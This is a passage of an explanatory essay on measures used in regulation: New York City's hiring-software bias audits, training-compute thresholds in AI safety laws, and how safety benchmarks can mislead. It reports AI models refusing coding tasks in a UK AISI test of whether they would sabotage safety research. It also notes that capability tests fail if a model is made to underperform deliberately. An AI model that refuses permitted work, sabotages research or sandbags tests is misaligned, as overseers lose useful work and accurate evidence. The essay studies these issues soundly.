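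Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for noncompliance at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed two low ratios, though it may have stopped using the software.

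If employers publish mainly their good results, the public record makes hiring software look fairer than it is. That would be gaming, but the evidence for it is only suggestive, because it comes from auditors' accounts of their experience and nobody has the unpublished reports to compare with the published ones.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, where an audit means the results for one tool and one type of job. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published any audits.

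The later study found that 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, while the earlier study found that only about 2 percent of ratios were that low. These results probably conflict much less than they seem to, because one is a share of audits and the other is a share of ratios, and an audit can contain 23 ratios. If each of the 23 had an independent 2.3 percent chance of being below 0.8, about 42 percent of audits would include at least one low ratio. The two studies also covered different periods.

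All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. None came from comparing men with women.

Missing data made many of the results hard to trust. In 83 percent of audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in a few audits, far more applicants lacked this data than had it. The rules require auditors to report the number of applicants without this data but to leave them out of the ratios.

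Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much missing demographic data could change the ratios. Suppose software selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 36 ÷ 150, or 24 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If it selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.43. With this method, 70 percent of the ratios they examined could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the share fell to 28 percent.

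About 16 percent of audit reports used invented test data, which the rules allow when an employer has too little historical data. The department chose not to set requirements for test data, to leave room for good practice to develop. In some of these reports, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator, which tends to give every group similar results but does not measure how the software treats people.

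Real data could also mislead, because employers may pool their records with those of other companies that use the same software. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some underlying results. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

The rule divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 percent of audits had at least one that did. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, so the published figures were not comparable even though the formula was simple.

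*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often holds the data and controls the software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

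### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and tested its complaint system by calling 311, the city's helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

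The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The department had largely ignored its own investigation procedures and had not consulted the city's technology office.

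These 17 are potential violations, and the department has not accepted all of them. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the count leaves out employers that published none. Those employers were less likely to be reviewed than ones that tried to comply.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. But under null compliance, the department would lack such evidence whether or not employers were obeying the law. Its guide asks complainants for the software's name and type, which applicants are unlikely to know unless the employer has disclosed them.

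Timko and Schmidt report that the law lets the department look for violations without waiting for a complaint, though Wright and colleagues had written that it does not. If the Comptroller's office is right, the department could have done more to find out which employers were required to get an audit.

### The case for a narrow duty

In the law's defense, it produced public figures where none had existed. Nobody publishes impact ratios for human recruiters, and one commenter on the draft rules complained that recruiters spend ten seconds on a CV and record no reasons. The impact ratio also measures what happened to people, whereas many ESG indicators measure whether a company has a policy. When the data are complete and the groups are large, the ratio is a reasonable guide to unequal selection, the harm it was designed to detect.

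Because the required tests were calculations, they were also easy enough to start with. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes how the audit firm Eticas turned them into a software tool, but also reports problems with the reliability of the data and with the ratio. Wright and colleagues, who are mostly critical of the law, think its best chance of doing good is to make employers consider whether they need the software. One employer told them that it no longer used such tools for jobs in New York. That reduces bias from software, but the effect on discrimination depends on how fairly the people who replaced it choose candidates.

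The critics mostly want to extend the audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend creating a public register, so that nobody has to search hundreds of websites, and requiring employers to file an audit before using the software. They also want auditors to cover more groups, show how much missing data could change each ratio, and measure selection at the scores employers actually use. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives it. An official would then only need to show that an employer uses such software to treat a missing audit as a violation.

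These changes would make the measure easier to read and more valid. Whether to add a pass mark is a harder choice, because it would force employers to act on bad results but also give them more reason to choose favourable data. Software could also meet the mark while assessing all candidates poorly.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to direct complaints properly, consult the city's technology experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported. The promised changes should therefore do more to improve checks of published audits than to find missing ones.

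Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which now has more money and staff. That warning covers the department's work as a whole, and it is too early to know how much of the enforcement will involve hiring software.

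Federal policy may be moving away from enforcement against unintended discrimination. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a June 2026 federal memo which argued that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on workplace discrimination. If federal agencies stop pursuing these cases, employers will have less to fear from publishing a low ratio, but also less reason to raise it. Private lawsuits would remain a risk. Mills also describes a case against the software company Workday that tests whether applicants can bring discrimination claims against vendors, whom Local Law 144 does not regulate.

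In October 2026 the City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills, including several on chatbots, AI models and advertising. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, set out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber wants narrow definitions and "clear, objective, publicly available standards" before enforcement begins. Businesses, like regulators, have reason to prefer duties that are easy to understand. But Local Law 144 had a published formula from the start, and its least clear part was its narrow definition of the software it covered.

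## Training compute as the legal trigger for AI safety duties

New York City's hiring law has a precise formula, but outsiders cannot tell which employers have to use it. Laws on the most capable AI models are meant to avoid that problem by covering models trained with more than a set amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If training compute is a poor measure of danger, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and be exempt from the tests and reports that the law requires for others.

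### Counting operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. This gives a rule of thumb:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

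Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens gives 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under California's threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula counts only the parameters used.

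An inspector can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the smaller model above would take 10,000 of these chips about 13 weeks, or longer in practice, since chips rarely reach full speed.

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, the long first run on a large body of text. At the time, fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total. Lawmakers chose broader definitions. California's SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The EU's AI Act includes the compute used to generate artificial training data.

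### The lines in force

The 10²⁶ figure comes from an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. President Trump later revoked the order, but three states adopted the number. The table draws on Heim and Koessler, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

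| Law | Line | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, keep the model secure, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report critical incidents, with the strictest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports |

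In the EU, exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption, which a developer can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking account of its size, training data, test results and number of users, and can change the threshold without new legislation. California defines a "frontier model" by training compute, so a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not one, however capable it is.

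### Why lawmakers chose compute

SB 53 states the reasons for choosing a measure, which mostly had to be inferred for ESG ratings and hiring audits. It requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and lists five things to consider. Three concern legibility: whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple that decision is, and whether the definitions are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The other two are consistency with federal and international thresholds, and the views of interested parties. The list does not include how well a definition separates dangerous models from harmless ones, although the law does set the general aim of covering models at the frontier.

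Supporters of compute thresholds also acknowledge that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws use compute mainly because of "the ease with which it can, albeit imperfectly, pre-identify potentially dangerous systems". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" but recommends it as a starting point because it is relatively easy to measure.

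This is the most direct evidence of selection for legibility in the cases so far, but the selection was mild. Supporters cared about validity but knowingly accepted less of it. They also had few alternatives, since nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. A regulator who wants a developer to protect a model from theft during training needs a way to identify it before training starts.

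New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones, and so closed a gap in the compute count. In March 2026 the state replaced that provision, along with a minimum compute cost of $100 million, with California's wording. Matching rules are easier for companies and officials to follow, which is a reason to adopt California's wording but does not show that New York found distilled models too hard to identify.

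Some of the three practical advantages are also weaker than others. Developers plan large training runs in detail, so they can usually estimate the total compute in advance. The estimate is less certain when the law also counts reinforcement learning that a developer may add months later. The total is simple to calculate once everyone agrees on what to include.

Verification is the weak point of using training compute as a legal trigger. Heim and Koessler suggested that the companies renting out computing power could confirm how much a developer had used without seeing its trade secrets. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would also have put duties on compute providers. The two state laws still rely on a measure that outsiders could in principle check, but they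 don't cover the compute providers, which are best placed to do so.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend using compute as an "initial filter" that picks out a few models for closer examination, but they say nobody should use it to measure risk. Tests of the selected models' abilities would determine which safeguards each one needs. Officials could require some precautions based on compute alone, but should let developers drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary.

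They describe a trade-off between how easily officials can measure something and how closely it tracks risk. They sensibly conclude that a crude measure should trigger only cheap, provisional duties, and that expensive duties should wait for a better measure. Other regulators work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts some ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site in detail only if it does. The EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although a platform with 44 million may be just as harmful.

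Compute is only a crude guide to risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. As an illustration, if each of these three links had a correlation of 0.8 and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals or power companies can cope with an attack.

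A correlation of that size could be good enough for a filter, depending on which errors the filter makes. A developer whose harmless model is flagged spends some money on tests and reports, but if a dangerous model is missed, nobody has to run the tests that would have revealed the danger. The defence therefore works only if the filter rarely misses dangerous models, and setting the compute threshold too high is worse than setting it too low.

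The EU has some protection against both mistakes, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. SB 53 has neither safeguard, though its drafters knew about the gap. One of the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

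### Frontier models below 10²⁶

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave the best evidence yet on whether the compute threshold catches the right models. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the LessWrong forum, quotes Anthropic's statement that many used "considerably less" and reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. These models were therefore below California's threshold even under the state's broad method of counting training compute.

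SB 53 could still apply to Anthropic if Kaplan's claim is true, because the law treats a company as a frontier developer once it has started to train a single model above the threshold. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework. But the law requires reports only for individual models that meet its definition of a frontier model, so a Claude model below the threshold could be among the most capable in the world without needing a report. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers most of these models, though Kaplan's statement is not enough to confirm that.

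Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Nesov's revised figures for Claude Opus 4 models show how easily that can happen:

| | Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The last column shows 6 × parameters × tokens, calculated from Nesov's inputs. Two modest changes together reduce the estimate by a factor of four, which moves the model from above California's threshold to below it. Nesov revised the guess to fit Anthropic's statement, so it is not independent confirmation of that statement.

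This weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute more than it weakens the claim that developers can count it. A state official who can demand records could do better than a forum user, but the public cannot check which models the law covers. Forecasts may be wrong for the same reason, because counts based on public estimates will be too high if the estimates are. The Center for Data Innovation cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

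### How far a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated this gain at about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations set in October 2023.

| Date | Operations needed to match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁶ | 2023 operations needed to match a new model trained with 10²⁶ |
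|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| October 2024 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| October 2025 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| October 2026 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

At this rate, the compute needed for a given ability halves about every four and a half months. The tenfold difference between the European and Californian thresholds equals only about 15 months of progress. After three years, a developer could match the 2023 model with less than 0.5 percent of the original compute.

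These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate of gain. If the gain were threefold a year, the 2026 entry in the middle column would be 3.7 × 10²⁴, eight times higher. Gains that developers achieve on very large models may also not carry over fully to small ones. But even at the slower rate, a model with the ability that worried officials in 2023 would now be far below both thresholds.

Officials could lower the threshold to keep up, but the law would then lose another advantage, which is that it affects only rich companies. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10²⁶-operation run at about $70 million in 2024. At the same prices, a run of 4.6 × 10²³ operations costs about $320,000, so a threshold at that level would cover many start-ups and university laboratories.

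Others think officials should raise the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation worries that as companies spend more on training, a rule meant for a handful of models will burden hundreds. Which side is right depends on whether a model's danger is absolute or relative to what newer models can do. A model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when better models appear, so the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. But a model that finds software flaws may matter less once companies have used newer models to repair them, so the threshold could rise. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the right direction is not obvious. A legislator who wants to cover both dangers needs a second criterion, because a single threshold cannot rise and fall at the same time.

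Little of this drift looks like gaming. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is difficult to game because, with a given training method, a developer cannot use less of it without making a weaker model. Companies look for better methods because chips are expensive and scarce, and they would do so even without the law. A company that deliberately stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay under the threshold would be gaming it, but no evidence so far shows a company doing this.

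### Distillation and run-time compute

A developer can also pass on a large model's ability without repeating its training. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the answers of a large "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the student has 50 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens that the teacher generated. Training the student takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 1 percent of the teacher's total.

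The two laws could treat this student differently. SB 53 counts the compute for the student's own training run and any later changes to it, which leaves the student far below the line. The EU also counts the compute used to produce artificial training data. A model uses about two operations per active parameter to write each token, so a teacher with 500 billion active parameters would use 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 10²⁵ operations, to write the student's 10¹³ tokens of training data. The student's total is then 1.3 × 10²⁵, just over the EU's line. Neither law appears to count the compute used to train the teacher. A student will not usually match its teacher at everything, but it can inherit abilities that would not be expected from its own compute.

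Simpler ways of shrinking a model, such as pruning, which removes parameters from a finished model, should cause less trouble. California counts the compute used in the original training run as well as in later modifications, so a frontier model pruned by its own developer still qualifies as a frontier model.

Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses after release. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10¹⁴ operations to write 500 tokens and 10¹⁶ to write 50,000. The longer output may contain a much better answer, but the training compute is the same for both. *Defending Compute Thresholds* points out that the equivalence between training and run-time compute could vary by task, so adding run-time compute to the total would not be straightforward.

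Figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, show how much ability can come from outside pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pre-training loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general ability. o1 had extra reinforcement learning and reasoned at length before it answered. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored lower than o1, at 137. Loss figures do not show how much compute each model used, but these do weaken the second link in Heim and Koessler's chain, from loss to ability. Heim and Koessler warned in 2024 that compute would become a worse guide if pre-training came to matter less.

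### Other triggers

Effective compute would adjust the count of training operations for more efficient methods. If a developer's methods are three times as efficient as an agreed baseline, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations counts as 1.5 × 10²⁶. This would correct for drift, but someone has to estimate the multiplier, and the developer has the best information and a reason to give a low figure. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than the raw count, but much harder to measure.

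In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers use pre-training loss to set common limits, which they would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. The limits would be voluntary, but a law could use the same measure. Kaplan objected that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, and that a developer can change the figure by adjusting its training or how it tests the model. A limit on loss would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Companies measure loss with their own code, so an official could not compare one company's figure with another's.

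Capability tests measure danger most directly, because they check whether a model can do something dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation wants a federal agency to define frontier models by the abilities relevant to these risks, and to keep the definition up to date. Such tests require a finished or nearly finished model, skilled testers, and a developer that does not deliberately make the model underperform. They may also be getting less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities a model needs for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Capability tests are therefore better for deciding what a developer must do about a model than for choosing which models to examine.

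Company size is the easiest trigger to read, since auditors already check revenue and spending, but it reveals little about any particular model. A new company could raise a billion dollars and train a powerful model before it earned anything, and SB 53's revenue test would exempt it from the strictest duties. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, is meant to cover such companies. Its tests of scale include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research, more than 500 AI staff, and the 10²⁶-operation threshold for training compute. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) explains that, to be covered, a company would also need to control a system above a capability threshold, which a new state commission would define.

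Designation lets an official name the companies or models that the law covers. The official can consider distillation, run-time reasoning and anything else that a formula leaves out. But a company cannot know in advance whether the law will apply to it, and it has a strong incentive to lobby the official who decides. The quality of the decision also depends on what the official can find out.

| Trigger | Can officials read it before training? | What it tends to miss |
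|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the developer's plans | Efficient and distilled models |
| Effective compute | Partly, with a disputed multiplier | Distilled models and run-time reasoning |
| Pre-training loss | Only as a forecast | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Capability tests | No | Abilities that nobody tested |
| Revenue or spending | Yes, from accounts | Powerful models from small companies |
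| Designation | Yes, if officials have enough information | Whatever officials have not heard about |

Combining these approaches would work better than using any one alone. The law could apply to companies based on their size or their largest training run, and then cover all their leading models, including those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This would solve most of the problem shown by Kaplan's figures, because the efficient models came from a company that was already large. Capability tests could then determine which models face the more expensive duties. Small companies with powerful models would still fall outside the law, but a power to designate models, like the EU's, could help close that gap.

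California is considering triggers that do not depend on a fixed compute threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that every AI company would have to follow. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), a bill introduced in December would apply to the five fastest-moving AI developers. It would limit the share of their computing power they could use for AI that improves itself, and a state office would adjust the limits every quarter.

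The Department of Technology's first report on SB 53's definitions is due by 1 January 2027. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan published Anthropic's figures, though the law also requires it to assess recent evidence. The department can only recommend a change, which the legislature would have to pass. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the definition each year by regulation.

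## Safety benchmark scores as evidence for regulators

Officials can use a compute threshold to choose which AI models to examine, but they need other evidence to draw conclusions about those models. Many laws and company reports rely on safety benchmarks for this evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Unlike a count of training operations, a benchmark score is based on the model's observed behavior. It supports a regulator's decision only if a model that answers the test questions safely also behaves safely once people are using it.

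AIRBench is a typical example. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests, such as one for instructions to make a bomb, with categories taken from government rules and company policies. A tester sends each request to the model, and a second AI model scores the response 1 for a proper refusal, 0 for dangerous help and 0.5 for something in between. If a model refuses 80 of 100 requests, partly answers 10 and fully answers 10, its average score is (80 + 5) ÷ 100, or 85 percent. A plain average like this gives every request the same weight, however much harm the answer could do.

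### Who relies on the scores

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them, and encourages work on benchmarks for high-risk systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, called for "robust, reliable, repeatable and standardized evaluations". Stanovsky and colleagues complain that neither text explains how to carry out these evaluations. The US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework also tells organisations to measure whether a system is trustworthy, but sets no figures, as Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box*.

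Developers publish test results when they release a model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists assessments of weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, with separate sections on fixed tests, resistance to jailbreaks and outside testing. Such a report gives readers much more than one score, but the developer chose most of its contents.

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that policymakers treat benchmarks as if they were technical standards. The US government defines a standard as an agreed way of doing something, which experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. A benchmark may not have gone through any such process, and the companies that sell AI help to design and promote many of them. The essay explains why an official might trust a score more than its origins justify. It does not show that company-designed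 benchmarks are less accurate, because it is about how people talk about tests.

### Safetywashing

A model can improve its score on a safety benchmark simply by becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happened with the models of the time. The title refers to presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety.

To summarize each model's general ability in one number, they put its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by this number and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation).

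For example, suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 24), or 0.8. The table gives some of the real results, with each benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
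| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving responses that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −0.67 |

Ordinary ability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average, so the top four benchmarks in the table were hard to distinguish from them. More capable models did worse on the bottom two. The smaller figures are imprecise because there were only 26 models, and the true value for Discrim-Eval could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

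The scoring formula alone can make a safety test measure ability. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model X is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent confidence, while model Y is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent. The Brier score averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. X scores 0.09 and Y scores 0.24, even though both are perfectly calibrated, because X is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between language models' accuracy and their Brier scores, but only 0.20 when they used a formula that isolates calibration.

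TruthfulQA scores also had a correlation of 0.83 with training compute. California's law treats models trained with more compute as more likely to be dangerous, while TruthfulQA tended to score them as safer. Both can be right, since a larger model may repeat fewer myths and also be more useful to somebody building a weapon. A single "safety score" that combined the two hazards would hide that one can fall while the other rises.

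A regulator who wants models to make fewer false statements may not care whether the number fell because of safety research or because the model got bigger. Ren and colleagues' objection is strongest when a company offers a score that improves with capability as evidence that it has worked on safety, or when the hazard also grows with capability. They recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. A low correlation would not show that a benchmark is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

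Companies sometimes use these tests for purposes their designers did not intend. BBQ, a test of bias, includes questions whose answers are stated in the text, for comparison with its ambiguous questions. Scores on these easier questions correlated with ability at 0.77, yet Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind reported them as a safety metric.

### What two reviews found missing

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 of them (81 percent) test only for known risks, using questions written in advance. Another 33 search for new versions of known risks, such as by automatically rewriting jailbreaks. Five cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely appear in safety tests, such as a model performing worse on unfamiliar data. Only two look for risks that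 nobody had anticipated. That number would be low even in a healthy field, because it is hard to write a fixed test for something nobody has thought of. It is harder to excuse that only 72 of the benchmarks come with a statement of which risks they leave out.

The reviewers also found that 79 percent of benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

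Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. They want benchmark designers to state blind spots, search more openly for new failures and include problems already known from other research. They also want designers to report uncertainty, justify their severity scales and tie their measures to real conditions of use. One proposal is to multiply the share of harmful requests a model answers by how often people make such requests. The table applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using the reviewers' refusal rates and their estimates of request frequency from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column is recalculated because two of the four results printed in the paper do not match its formula.

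| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million queries | Answered per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,014 |

The model refuses violent requests least often, but it answers about six times as many sexual requests because people make far more of them. Frequency alone is a poor guide to danger, though. Few people would ask for help with a biological weapon, but one good answer could do more harm than all the others. The adjustment for frequency therefore also needs a severity scale, which most benchmarks lack.

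Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found that 165 were only in English and 137 had stale code repositories. Benchmarks also used similar names for different measurements. A "safety score" could mean that a model never leaked forbidden information, that it suited its answers to individual users' needs, or that it met weighted medical criteria. An official who compared two companies' safety scores could therefore be comparing unrelated things. Solanke has not yet counted how many names clash, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

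Solanke recommends that each benchmark publish exactly how it calculates its metrics, that anyone using a set of tests to justify releasing a model check the set for gaps, and that designers maintain their tests after publication. These changes require little effort, and the first would make scores easier to understand without making them less valid.

Yu and colleagues say that benchmark designers have favoured predefined questions about familiar risks partly because this makes measurement easier. This resembles choosing measures because they are easy to read, although mostly researchers, not regulators, made the choices. The lack of a better method explains only some of the gaps, because more demanding tests already exist.

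### The model that refuses everything

A model that refused every request would score 100 percent on AIRBench. It would be useless, and its score would not show whether it could tell a dangerous request from a harmless one.

A joint score fixes this. The tester writes requests in pairs, one that the model should refuse and a similar one that it should answer, and gives credit only when the model gets both right. Adding a separate helpfulness test and averaging the two results does not fix the problem. The table shows how four invented models would score.

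| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Usually judges correctly | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80–90% |

The last model's joint score, the share of pairs it gets right, is 90 percent if its mistakes all fall in the same pairs and 80 percent if none do.

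Solanke describes a benchmark called NESSiE, in which the model has to give information to people who should have it and withhold it from people who should not. For example, an office assistant might have to give a door code to an employee but not to a visitor. The method depends on pairing harmful requests with similar harmless ones. If the harmful requests all mentioned chemicals and the harmless ones were all about baking, a model could do well by refusing anything that mentioned chemicals.

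Refusals can also make results look reassuring in tests of a model's own conduct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, both from Anthropic, often refused the tasks. Refusing a task is not sabotage, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if it had accepted.

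### A penalty on written reasoning

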